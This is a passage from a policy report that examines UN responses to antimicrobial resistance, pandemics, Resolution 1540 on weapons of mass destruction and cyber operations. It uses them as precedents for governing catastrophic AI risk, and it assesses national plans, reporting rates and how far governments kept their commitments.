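At the second high-level meeting, in 2024, UN Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed said the 2016 declaration had "generated significant momentum" and that more than 90 percent of countries now had plans. The dates make it doubtful that the 2016 meeting led to the plans, though her listeners could easily have concluded that it did.

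In May 2015, sixteen months before leaders met in New York, the World Health Assembly adopted the global action plan. At this assembly, which WHO holds in Geneva, health ministries represent their countries. According to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Tracking implementation progress of AMR national action plans*, the decision committed every WHO member to develop, carry out and monitor a national plan. Members had until May 2017 to have one. The 79 countries that reported plans that year were therefore doing what their health ministries had promised in Geneva, and many had probably begun before the New York meeting.

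WHO had also launched its global surveillance system for resistance in 2015. The annual survey follows from the Geneva decision too, because the global plan required the agencies to report on progress every two years. Some governments had started earlier, including India, which began a national programme in 2013, according to *Current status of antimicrobial resistance in Indian healthcare system*.

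The effects of the two requests cannot be separated after 2017. The number of countries with plans more than doubled by 2024, but all of those countries had received both requests, and the New York declaration endorsed the Geneva plan as its blueprint. No group of states made only one of the two promises, so a fair comparison isn't possible. The New York meeting cannot have been the original reason for the plans, but it may well have helped some health ministries get a plan past reluctant colleagues, since the head of government had now endorsed it as well.

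The 2016 meeting more plausibly led to the creation of some international bodies. According to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*, the coordination group that the meeting set up recommended three of them in its 2019 report to the Secretary-General. The first was a Global Leaders Group of prominent politicians and experts, which began work in 2020. The second was a platform for governments, companies and charities, which followed in 2022. The third, a scientific panel, took much longer. The meeting also made resistance a regular item on the G7 and G20 agendas, and the G20 set up a hub to track research spending.

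Research funding rose at first and later fell, though sources disagree about when the decline began. Rodi and colleagues cite one count of $994 million pledged in 2014 and $1.8 billion in 2017, so part of the increase may have come before the 2016 meeting. By the hub's own count, pledges fell from $1.4 billion in 2017 to $830 million in 2020. Ngo, who works at the hub, says funding rose until 2020 and declined afterwards.

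### What governments promised in 2024

The Assembly held its second high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance on 26 September 2024. According to the transcript in *High-level Meeting on Antimicrobial Resistance* (Barbados Prime Minister's Office, 2024), the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, asked whether the meeting approved the declaration before anybody had made a speech. He heard no objection and moved on, so a government with no view on the text could stay silent.

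The 2024 declaration included numerical targets, but not on the most divisive subject, the use of antimicrobials in farming and food production. In 2023, 34 of the 157 countries that reported to the World Organisation for Animal Health were still using these drugs to make animals grow faster. An early draft of the declaration proposed cutting use in farming and food production by 30 percent. According to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, the final text only commits governments to reduce it "meaningfully" by 2030. Removing the number made agreement easier, but it also means nobody can say whether a country is meeting the commitment.

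In 2024, governments promised to cut deaths associated with antimicrobial resistance by 10 percent by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 to about 4.46 million. This covers all deaths in which a resistant infection played a part, so vaccines and clean water could lower the figure even if drugs worked no better. The estimate for 2021, 4.71 million, is almost halfway to the target, but it comes from a later study than the 2019 figure and covers a year before the promise. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) cites one study that found a steep increase in resistance among children with common infections in poorly equipped places, and another that found persistent overuse of antibiotics in 72 percent of the countries and territories with data.

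The declaration calls for $100 million to help at least 60 percent of countries have funded plans by 2030. Split evenly among 117 countries, or 60 percent of WHO's members, that is about $855,000 each, a tiny fraction of what Britain spends at home. The money is meant to attract further funding, some of it through a trust fund that the agencies set up in 2019. In the 2024 survey, 29 percent of the countries that responded had a costed, budgeted and monitored plan, and 10 percent had set money aside in the national budget, so progress towards the target depends heavily on what counts as "funded". Fletcher reports that two years later, the draft text for a ministerial conference in Abuja, Nigeria, still put the share of plans with adequate financing at about 10 percent.

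The Assembly invited the four organisations to set up an independent scientific panel in 2025, "making use of existing resources", as the International Centre for Antimicrobial Resistance Solutions (ICARS) quotes the text. On 5 December 2025, Munoz Tellez (2025), in *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)*, expected a launch five days later. The organisations launched the panel in Abuja on 7 December 2026, almost a year after the deadline. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), they have yet to choose its 30 experts and hope to hold the first plenary meeting in 2027, which would be eight years after the coordination group proposed the panel. By comparison, the UN's scientific panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026.

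The 2024 declaration had requested a new global plan. In May, a draft of that plan, *Draft updated global action* (2026), listed the panel among bodies that "have been established", although the panel had no members yet.

Governments have already met the declaration's target of having 95 percent of countries answer the annual survey, with 96 percent answering in 2024. This was the easiest target to meet because it only requires officials to fill in a form.

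The Abuja conference, meant to follow up the 2024 promises, took place after long delays. On its opening day Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, ordered the health minister and other ministers to report every year on how they were carrying out the national plan, including any funding gaps, allAfrica reported. The conference probably explains at least the timing of the order, because a host government wants something to announce. The conference's Abuja Compact contains commitments on domestic financing and accountability, but Adebowale-Tambe (2026), in *AMR*, still called inadequate financing a major obstacle to carrying out the plans, particularly in poorer countries.

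### Laboratories and the people who run them

To know which drugs still work, a country needs laboratories that can grow bacteria from patients, test them against antibiotics and send the results to a national office. More countries now have some of this national expertise. By 2024, 130 countries had joined WHO's surveillance system, and 104 of them had sent it data on resistance at least once between 2021 and 2023. National reporting of bloodstream infections grew by an average of 22.7 percent a year from 2016 to 2024.

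The survey shows slower growth in recent years. The number of countries reporting that at least one reference laboratory could test all the critical bacteria on WHO's list rose from 108 in 2022 to 128 in 2024. But more countries answered in 2024, and the share of respondents reporting this rose only from 65 to 69 percent. For fungi, the share stayed at 41 percent. The 2024 declaration sets a target for 80 percent of countries to be able to test for both by 2030.

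Low-income countries improved more than others in surveillance. Twelve of 26 reported a standardised national system in 2024, compared with eight of 25 in 2022, while the share among high-income countries fell. *Country governance of antimicrobial resistance (AMR) surveillance* examined survey answers between 2019 and 2024 and also found that low- and middle-income countries generally strengthened their surveillance arrangements and moved closer to high-income countries.

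It is hard to tell whether the plans themselves produced this expertise, because nearly every country now has one and too few are without one for a useful comparison. WHO's European region found in 2019 that the burden of resistance was related to how far countries had carried out their plans, but a country with good hospitals is likely to do well on both.

Coordination has grown less than testing. In 2024, 100 countries reported having no working formal body to coordinate ministries, which the survey defines as one with government leadership, regular meetings and operating funds. Environment ministries were taking part in 145 countries, up from 108 in 2022. Many of the new laboratories do not contribute to national surveillance. In 57 countries, those that test samples from animals and food keep the results for their own use. No low-income or lower-middle-income country had made resistance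 a systematic part of training for health workers.

Foreign donors paid for much of the growth in poorer countries. Britain's Fleming Fund, an aid programme that began in 2015, bought equipment for laboratories in Africa and Asia and trained their staff. Neither declaration could provide this help, but it also left the countries dependent on British aid. The fund and the Geneva request both predate the New York meeting, though the British government was campaigning for all three.

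In 2025 the British government decided to close the Fleming Fund as part of wider cuts to aid. Fletcher reported in October 2026 that the UN institutions leading the work on resistance were also short of money. Laboratories, unlike written plans, need money every month for test materials and trained staff. Countries that relied on the fund for these now have to find the money elsewhere or do fewer tests. As of 2024, none of the poorer countries among them had set aside any money for resistance in their national budgets.

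## Pandemic preparedness, from Ebola in 2014 to the 2026 review

Pandemics are a closer comparison for catastrophic AI risk than HIV or drug resistance. Drug-resistant infections kill people every day, but a severe pandemic may not arrive for decades, so a government that prepares for one has to pay for laboratories, stockpiles and trained staff long before anyone can tell whether it needed them. The Security Council took up Ebola in 2014 during an epidemic, while the General Assembly's meetings of 2023 and 2026 dealt mainly with outbreaks that had not happened yet.

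### Ebola at the Security Council

Laboratories confirmed Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, and WHO declared an international emergency in August. On 18 September the UN Security Council, which had discussed HIV fourteen years earlier, unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told members that cases were doubling every three weeks and that the response had to grow about twentyfold, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). Speaking by video from Liberia, a Médecins Sans Frontières health worker described people sitting at the gates of its treatment centres "begging for their lives".

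As with HIV, the Council did not use its binding powers. It urged states to send field hospitals, medical staff, laboratories and aircraft, but set no amounts or deadlines. It also called on them to lift the general travel and border restrictions that were isolating Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. Ban announced UNMEER, the UN's first emergency health mission, and it had staff in Ghana before the end of the month.

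Most of the help came directly from governments, and some had decided before the vote. President Barack Obama had announced two days earlier that the United States would send up to 3,000 troops to Liberia, and Cuba had already promised 165 health workers for Sierra Leone. The American ambassador told the Council that 130 countries had co-sponsored the resolution, more than any previous Council resolution, but that their concern would achieve nothing without far more help.

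Donors paid more slowly than they pledged. The UN asked for about $1 billion in September, and by 21 October donors had pledged $50 million to its dedicated fund. They gave much more through other channels. Karen Grépin, a health economist, counted $2.89 billion in pledges by the end of December, of which donors had paid about $1.09 billion.

Much of the help for Liberia arrived after new cases there had begun to fall. The eleven treatment units that American forces built had treated only 28 Ebola patients by April 2015, the *New York Times* reported. Sierra Leone's epidemic peaked later, so foreign help did more good there. Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated that the extra treatment beds prevented about 57,000 infections in Sierra Leone. The whole epidemic infected about 28,600 people and killed 11,300.

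UNMEER closed in July 2015. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's response advised against creating another such mission for a health emergency, preferring to strengthen WHO itself.

Some of the resolution's sponsors did not do what it asked. The draft published by the UN Security Council (2014) lists Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as sponsors, although both had closed land borders with affected neighbours. Côte d'Ivoire kept its borders closed until 2016. Australia and Canada, also sponsors, stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries about six weeks after the vote. These governments took a national position on travel by sponsoring the resolution, but they either abandoned it or had never followed it.

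### What governments promised in 2020 and 2023

The General Assembly held a special session on COVID-19 on 3 and 4 December 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Most leaders sent recorded speeches. The session adopted no political declaration, so governments had no new commitments to report on.

Health ministries made the more important decision a year later in Geneva, when the World Health Assembly agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. Work on drug resistance had followed the same order, with a request from Geneva before the meeting in New York.

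In September 2023 the General Assembly held its first high-level meeting on pandemic preparedness. Eleven governments, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela, objected to the declaration beforehand, largely because of a dispute about sanctions, but the Assembly adopted it in October without a vote. Governments promised in general terms to improve surveillance, train health workers, find more money and share vaccines more fairly. The declaration contained few dates, but in it the Assembly encouraged the negotiators in Geneva to finish the treaty and a revision of WHO's health rules by May 2024, and scheduled a review meeting for 2026.

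### Readiness scores and COVID-19

The International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, legally require almost every state to be able to detect, assess and report dangerous outbreaks. The first deadline was 2012, but by late 2014, with Ebola spreading, only 64 governments had told WHO that they met the requirements.

States also have to report on their own readiness every year. The worldwide average score was in the low to mid sixties out of 100 just before COVID-19 and was still there in the years just after. WHO changed the questionnaire in 2021, so the scores from before and after are not strictly comparable, but they show no large improvement after a pandemic that killed millions.

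Since 2016 countries have also been able to request a Joint External Evaluation. Officials first score their own country, and then a team of foreign experts visits for about a week, questions the evidence and agrees final scores with the officials. More than a hundred countries had completed one before COVID-19 appeared. Feng-Jen Tsai and Rebecca Katz compared early evaluations with governments' own reports and found that governments had generally given themselves higher scores.

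The evaluations gave ministries a detailed list of weaknesses, and many wrote plans for fixing them. But the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up after Ebola, reported that 59 countries had completed such a plan by July 2019 and none had fully financed it. Plans on drug resistance had the same problem.

COVID-19 then tested whether countries with high preparedness scores would fare better. American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit had published the best-known ranking, the Global Health Security Index, in October 2019. It placed the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries. Both had far higher death rates in the pandemic's first year than New Zealand, which was 35th, or Vietnam, which was 50th.

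Najmul Haider and colleagues found in 2020 that neither the index nor the external evaluations correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. A larger 2022 study in the *Lancet* compared 177 countries, adjusting for differences such as age, and found no link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. But it found fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

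Not everyone accepts that the scores were useless. Poor countries tend to score badly, but their young populations and uncounted deaths make their pandemic results look better than they were. When Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) compared deaths above the normal level and adjusted for age, countries with higher index scores did better. Some of these researchers had helped to produce the index, but their correction is reasonable. Even after it, the United States remains a glaring exception, with the top score and more than a million deaths.

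The most plausible explanation is that the scores measured a country's capacity rather than how its leaders would use it. Even if a laboratory identifies a virus within a day, the government can ignore the result for a month. A government could also ignore the findings of a national office for assessing frontier AI.

### How blocs formed positions on the Pandemic Agreement

Governments had to answer harder questions in the treaty negotiations than in the declarations. Vaccine makers need a new virus's genetic sequence and samples of the virus, which often come from poorer countries. Those countries want a guaranteed share of the vaccines in return. Indonesia stopped sending its bird flu samples to WHO in early 2007 for this reason.

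The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, a year later than planned. WHO describes it as a legally binding instrument, but it does not yet bind any country. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none against, and eleven abstained, including Italy, Poland and Russia. The United States had left the talks in January. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Governments left the details to a later annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

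Countries negotiating the annex have since divided mainly by income. The Africa Group works closely with the Group for Equity, 33 mostly developing countries that include Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. The European Union leads the other side. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the rival models that the Africa Group and the EU had put forward by July. Both models would use a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and require binding contracts, but they differ on who controls the material and when a user starts to owe something for it. Ramakrishnan (2026) gives a detailed account of the September round in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

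| Question | Africa Group and many other developing countries | EU and many other rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data? | The country or region that supplies them | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| When do users take on obligations? | When they get access | Depends on the user, the purpose and any later sale |
| When must a country report a new pathogen? | After assessing the risk itself | Within 24 hours of identifying it |
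| When are vaccines and other benefits due? | From the early stages of an outbreak | Some accept this only for a pandemic |

These are national positions in the strict sense, and they are now very specific. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mainly from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, submitted complete draft contracts for companies to sign. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that obligations covering every user from the earliest stages of research would slow science and burden small firms. By September 2026 the developing countries' blocs were united on the need for binding contracts (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That month the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement (Cullinan 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises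 ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

Small delegations could hardly have followed the talks alone. Between 22 June and 13 November 2026, the formal rounds and informal sessions took up 37 working days, and a small mission in Geneva may have only one diplomat for health, who also covers other subjects. Some sessions were hybrid, so officials could join from their own countries, but most small states relied on a bloc to speak for them. When the ninth round opened in November, Algeria spoke for the Africa Group and three other countries, Pakistan for the eastern Mediterranean and India for south-east Asia (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

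A bloc gives a small state bargaining power and a draft contract that its own lawyers might never have had time to write. Groups like Third World Network also publish line-by-line commentary that a delegation can use. But outsiders can't tell which of the 80 governments had worked out what the contracts would require of them. A country could support its bloc for years even if no one in its health ministry could assess a data access system. The treaty process clearly produced positions, but it is much weaker evidence of national expertise.

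Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. Nine rounds have ended without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported substantial progress on access and benefits in November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds will follow in January, February and March. No state can sign the agreement until the annex is ready, and sixty must then ratify it before it takes effect.

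### The 2026 review

The review that governments had promised in 2023 took place in New York on 25 September 2026. The UN General Assembly's *Scope, modalities, format and organization of the high-level meeting* (2025) called for all states to agree on a "concise and action oriented" declaration before the meeting. Each delegation could speak for three minutes.

The consensus collapsed on the day of the meeting. The United States, which had by then left WHO, objected to what it called "divisive ideologies" in the text and to the text's references to the unfinished annex. Fletcher (2026) reported in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* that Peru had expected to adopt the declaration that afternoon, and that Cabo Verde had spoken as if the meeting were already adopting it.

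The EU set out "explicit red lines" but did not block the text. Its red lines particularly concerned compulsory licensing, in which a government lets a firm make a patented product without the owner's consent. Germany and the EU insisted that companies should transfer technology only voluntarily. Italy said it had supported neither the Pandemic Agreement nor the 2024 changes to the health regulations, because it thought they gave WHO too much power over states. India said the declaration must not prejudge the negotiations on the annex.

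On 12 October the Assembly adopted the declaration by 153 votes to 3. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against it, while New Zealand and Paraguay abstained, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). Another 35 members did not vote. The American objection had the useful side effect of making governments choose in public. But a yes vote was weak evidence of what a government wanted, because both enthusiastic supporters and governments with serious reservations could cast one.

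Governments kept some of their 2023 promises. They revised the health regulations on 1 June 2024, roughly on time, and held the review meeting. They also adopted the Pandemic Agreement, but a year late and without the annex that would bring it into force. They made less progress on the broader promises. The July draft of the 2026 declaration, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), recognised progress since 2023 but described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". The adopted version put the shortfall in preparedness funding at about $15 billion a year. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank had estimated a gap of $10.5 billion in international funding. The two estimates may cover different things, but they don't suggest that the gap had closed.

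WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the new declaration contained commitments to "concrete, measurable and urgent action", according to ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026). A coalition that had campaigned for a strong declaration welcomed the adoption but found few measurable commitments or deadlines, according to its statement carried by allAfrica, *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026). The coalition's judgement is more convincing because it had little reason to play down its own success. It also asked for every country to have a preparedness plan involving several ministries, which governments have evidently not yet achieved. The next review is due in about two years.

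### During a crisis and between crises

Ebola led governments to send soldiers, doctors and more than a billion dollars within about four months. The later meetings, held between crises, produced declarations, a treaty that is not yet open for signature and some well-developed positions on how to share vaccines. The comparison is partly unfair to those meetings, because preparation has no obvious end point and its successes are hard to see. The Security Council was also not solely responsible for the 2014 response, since frightened governments had their own reasons to act.

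Politicians also have weaker incentives to prepare than to respond. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on prevention. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about fifteen dollars in later damage. A UN meeting can remind leaders of these savings, but it cannot make voters reward them for preparing. According to ABC News, by September 2026 wars, natural disasters and AI had taken much of the attention world leaders once gave to pandemics.

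Resources that arrive during a crisis also tend to go to the most recent threat. The West African epidemic led to the first licensed Ebola vaccine, which protects against Zaire, the species of the virus behind that epidemic. In 2026 a different species, Bundibugyo, began spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Scientists had known about Bundibugyo since 2007, but WHO did not add a test for it to its emergency list until July, after the outbreak began. Within a month of the start of the response, the country had four laboratories able to process nearly 1,000 samples.

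Even so, Ebola cases doubled every three weeks, which was slow enough for a late response to save lives in Sierra Leone. A loss-of-control incident might move faster, and governments would then have to rely on whatever staff and agreements they already had.

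## Resolution 1540 and compulsory reports on weapons of mass destruction

The Security Council can order governments to prepare for a threat before it arrives. It did this in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors (anyone not acting for a government, such as terrorists and smugglers). The resolution also asked each state to report within six months. The Council gave no such order for AIDS or Ebola, so Resolution 1540 is a good test of whether states respond better to an order than to an invitation.

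Existing treaties dealt mainly with governments' own weapons and bound only the states that had joined. In October 2003 American and European officials diverted a ship bound for Libya that was carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, and Malaysia had no general law controlling such exports.

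Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council take binding measures once it has found a threat to international peace. According to Chatham House, a research institute in London, the Council had already called the spread of these weapons such a threat in 1992, and repeating this finding allowed it to lay down binding rules. Resolution 1373 of 2001 had also set a recent precedent for a general rule by requiring all countries to adopt counter-terrorism laws, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* notes.

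Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), states "shall" give non-state actors no support in getting weapons of mass destruction, and "shall" adopt and enforce laws against making, possessing, transporting or financing them. States must also account for dangerous materials, guard them, police their borders and control exports. The resolution only "calls upon" states to report, but the chairman of its committee told the Security Council in December 2004 that all states "have to" do so.

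### Fifteen states make a law

The five permanent members spent months on an American draft before showing it to the ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will, which follows disarmament talks. Other governments then pressed for a public debate, which took place on 22 April 2004.

India warned that the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly if it began to legislate. A national parliament can refuse to join a treaty, but it could not refuse a resolution that fifteen governments adopted for all 191 member states. Pakistan, an elected member at the time, doubted that a body in which five members kept nuclear weapons should take charge of non-proliferation for everyone else. It still voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously.

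Supporters replied that the threat of terrorism was too urgent to wait for a treaty, which could take years to negotiate and would not bind states that declined to join. The Council left governments free to write their own laws under their own procedures, and stated that the resolution did not alter existing treaties. In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), the lawyer Stefan Talmon accepted that the Council could make general rules if they were proportionate and necessary to keep the peace.

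This reply addresses the question of urgency better than the question of consent. The Council first set up the committee for no more than two years but has since extended it to November 2032, a total of 28 years, which would have been long enough to negotiate a treaty that states could choose to join.

### How a report becomes a matrix

The committee has the same fifteen members as the Council and at first hired eight experts to help read the reports. According to the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2006), the experts turned the resolution into a standard form, or matrix, that follows its paragraphs. For each duty, the matrix has separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, each divided into laws and enforcement. The experts filled in a matrix for each state from its report and public documents, and the committee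 sent it to the government for corrections and missing details.

By 2016 the matrix had 332 boxes for each country. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains the marks in these boxes. An X means the experts found evidence of a relevant measure, and a question mark means the evidence is incomplete or may not be relevant. "NA" means the duty does not apply, and a blank means there is too little information.

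If a country cites a customs law against "dangerous goods", the experts might enter a question mark under biological exports, because the law does not mention pathogens. If parliament then adds a list of pathogens, the box gets an X, even if no customs officer could recognise any of them. The committee warns that an X does not mean a state has fully met its duty, and that the matrices do not measure compliance.

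### Who reported

Only 59 states met the deadline of 28 October 2004. The chairman sent five rounds of reminders to the rest. The figures for later dates come from his December 2004 statement to the Council, the 2006 report, the 1540 Committee (2005, 2016) and its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025).

| Date | States that had ever reported | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2004 (deadline) | 59 of 191 | 31% |
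| 5 December 2004 | 86 of 191 | 45% |
| 16 December 2005 | 124 of 191 | 65% |
| 20 April 2006 | 129 of 191 | 68% |
| 25 April 2016 | 176 of 193 | 91% |
| 19 November 2025 | 185 of 193 | 96% |

Of the 62 states that had not reported by April 2006, 55 were in Africa, the Caribbean and the South Pacific. The committee said that governments did not fully understand the request, lacked capacity or had other priorities. Some also saw no need for laws about materials they did not have. The committee answered that smugglers could still use their territory.

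This list omits doubts about the Council's authority, which a committee of the Council had little reason to include. But India and Pakistan, which had voiced such doubts, both reported before the end of 2004. Most of the states that did not report were small or poor, so a shortage of staff probably mattered more than objections of principle.

The Council's request had only a slightly higher response rate than the General Assembly's request for reports on HIV. Two years after Resolution 1540, 68 percent of members had reported, compared with 54 percent in the first HIV round, two years after the special session. The HIV figure later reached 93 percent in a single round, whereas the figures in the table count any state that has reported at least once. Describing its weapons laws also took a state more work than answering UNAIDS's twenty yes-or-no questions, which may explain part of the difference.

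UNAIDS was better than the 1540 Committee at getting governments to report again. By April 2016 states had sent the committee 427 reports, but 331 of these dated from 2004 to 2008, and 61 states had reported only once. In June 2024 the committee approached the eight states that had never reported, and it met with several of them. It wrote to all eight again in September 2025, but the number of states that had reported was still 185 in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The Security Council has not punished any government for failing to report.

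### What the matrices recorded

The *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) recorded 30,632 measures in place out of a possible 64,076, or 48 percent. The total had risen by about 7 percent since 2011. Western states had 85 percent of the possible measures in place and Eastern Europe 80 percent, followed by Asia-Pacific with 41 percent, Latin America and the Caribbean with 39 percent and Africa with 28 percent.

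The share was 51 percent for nuclear weapons, 50 percent for chemical weapons and 42 percent for biological weapons. The committee's background paper for the review also counted the states with particular controls in 2011 and 2016.

| Control | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border controls | 163 → 178 | 166 → 179 | 167 → 176 |
| Export-control laws | 116 → 137 | 124 → 130 | 113 → 103 |
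| Lists of controlled items | 79 → 94 | 85 → 108 | 72 → 77 |

The background paper describes a "steady increase" in export and border controls, but the number of states with biological export laws fell by ten. Ten governments are unlikely to have repealed their laws. The fall may instead come from the committee's revision of the matrix in 2013 or from experts reading some laws more strictly. Changes in method could also explain part of the increase in other controls. The experts had also begun to rely more on public information, so they could add measures to a state's matrix without hearing anything new from its government.

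Biological controls lag partly because the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate and gives states fewer specific duties. The nuclear and chemical treaties have permanent organisations that also press governments to legislate. The number of states with a legal ban on non-state actors making chemical weapons rose from 135 to 161 between 2011 and 2016. Both the Council and the chemical weapons organisation contributed to this increase.

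A country's need also mattered more here than it did with the science councils Finnemore studied. The committee found that countries with larger nuclear industries had more of the nuclear measures in place. Countries with little to guard had less reason to act, even though the resolution was binding.

Export controls took especially long. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export-control laws, 22 years after the Council required them. Malaysia passed its law in April 2010, the month its prime minister attended President Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington. American pressure may well have contributed more to the law's passage than the resolution, which was by then six years old.

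### Laws on paper

The committee found that states had mostly added laws in the nuclear field, without a matching increase in enforcement. In 2016, twelve years after the Council ordered states to ban non-state actors from possessing biological weapons, only 116 of the 193 members had a specific ban. Very few had laws written to stop the financing of these weapons, and the experts had mostly counted counter-terrorism financing laws that could possibly cover it.

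It is harder to show that governments copied laws they had no intention of using. They can easily find texts to copy. VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments carry out treaties, publishes a sample act covering biological weapons and the related parts of Resolution 1540. The committee also built a database of national laws for states to consult, but warned them not to treat any of these as a sufficient model. A borrowed text is not proof of bad faith, because a country with few legal drafters has little reason to write its own definition of a toxin. Missing inspections and penalties are better evidence that a law exists only on paper.

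### Who does the work at home

The first reports did not reliably show national expertise. After the committee sent governments their matrices and asked for more information, 79 states replied, and the committee had about 67 percent more relevant information. The committee concluded that the matrix had helped officials understand what to report. Some governments evidently had more laws than they had first reported. A fuller matrix can also reflect the skill of the experts in New York, who look for laws that officials have not listed.

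By March 2026, 157 states had named a national contact point for the resolution, though naming one does not by itself give a state expertise. The committee trains these officials, but its December 2025 course in Panama was the first for Latin America and the Caribbean since 2016.

Visits seem to have done more. By 2016 the committee had visited 21 states at their invitation, and some visits led directly to a draft report or a national action plan. In April 2026 Costa Rica brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions to work on its plan, at a workshop that UNODA helped organise and Germany paid for. The number of recorded measures in Africa grew faster than the world average between 2011 and 2016, and the committee linked this to its closer work with African governments and the African Union. UNESCO's staff had worked similarly with governments on science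 councils. Even so, only 39 states had submitted a national action plan by November 2025.

Poor states could also ask for help with drafting laws, training and equipment. By 2006, 32 states had asked for help and 46 had offered it. By 2016, 59 states had asked. In the years covered by the 2016 review, each request received more than three positive responses on average, but these were only offers. The committee called matching requests with offers one of its most challenging tasks, and said it needed to handle requests that required dedicated funding better. Donors often ran programmes without telling the committee, so its records cannot show how many requests went unmet.

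In 2025 the committee received only five new requests for help, although 46 states and 20 organisations were offering it. More governments probably needed help. A ministry has to understand a duty quite well before it can write a detailed request, and the ministries with the fewest experts are the least able to do so.

### A similar resolution on AI

The Council may already have covered part of catastrophic AI risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that the Council start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Resolution 1540 requires states to ban non-state actors from developing such weapons, whatever tools they use. A new resolution could add duties for AI developers, but many governments would first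 have to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 has required since 2004.

Loss of control would be much harder to cover. The Council could tell states to keep nuclear weapons from every private company because no company has a lawful use for one. The companies that build frontier AI are also non-state actors, but most governments want their products, so a resolution would have to define which systems and conduct it covers. In 2004 the Council could refer to materials and equipment that treaties and national control lists already named. Frontier AI has no comparable list, although Secretary-General Guterres called in November for "common baselines", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier development can be open to verification and independent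 audit.

The Council would also need to find that AI threatens international peace, and all five permanent members would have to support the text or abstain. In 2004 the permanent members gave up very little, since the resolution left their own arsenals alone and the United States had written the draft. A binding resolution on frontier AI would restrict the United States and China most, because they have the leading developers. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that in September the United States rejected international AI controls while China called for shared governance. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes how even a non-binding Council statement on terrorism that month reportedly involved tense talks over its wording on technology.

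If such a resolution passed and states responded as they did to 1540, about a third would report on time. Many would probably list existing laws on computer crime or data protection, much as the 1540 matrices include counter-terrorism laws. Someone would then have to judge whether those laws were relevant to frontier AI.

A Security Council committee may struggle to do that, because any member can hold up its work. In March 2026 the 1540 committee had no chair, and three of its nine expert posts were vacant. Russia wanted the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wanted less oversight. The United States also complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

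## Cyber operations and the request for national legal positions

The UN has asked governments for their legal views on cyber operations, which is closer to what campaigners want for AI than its request under Resolution 1540 for governments to report the laws they had passed. Experts from 15 governments agreed in 2013 that international law applies to states' use of computers, and UN bodies have since repeatedly invited each government to explain how it applies. The General Assembly later made a similar request about autonomous weapons. By mid-2026, 37 of the 193 member states had published their own positions on cyber operations.

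### An intrusion that breaks nothing

Suppose a foreign intelligence service hacks the tax office of Toravia, the invented country. It reads files for six months without deleting or damaging anything, until an engineer notices. Has the foreign state broken international law?

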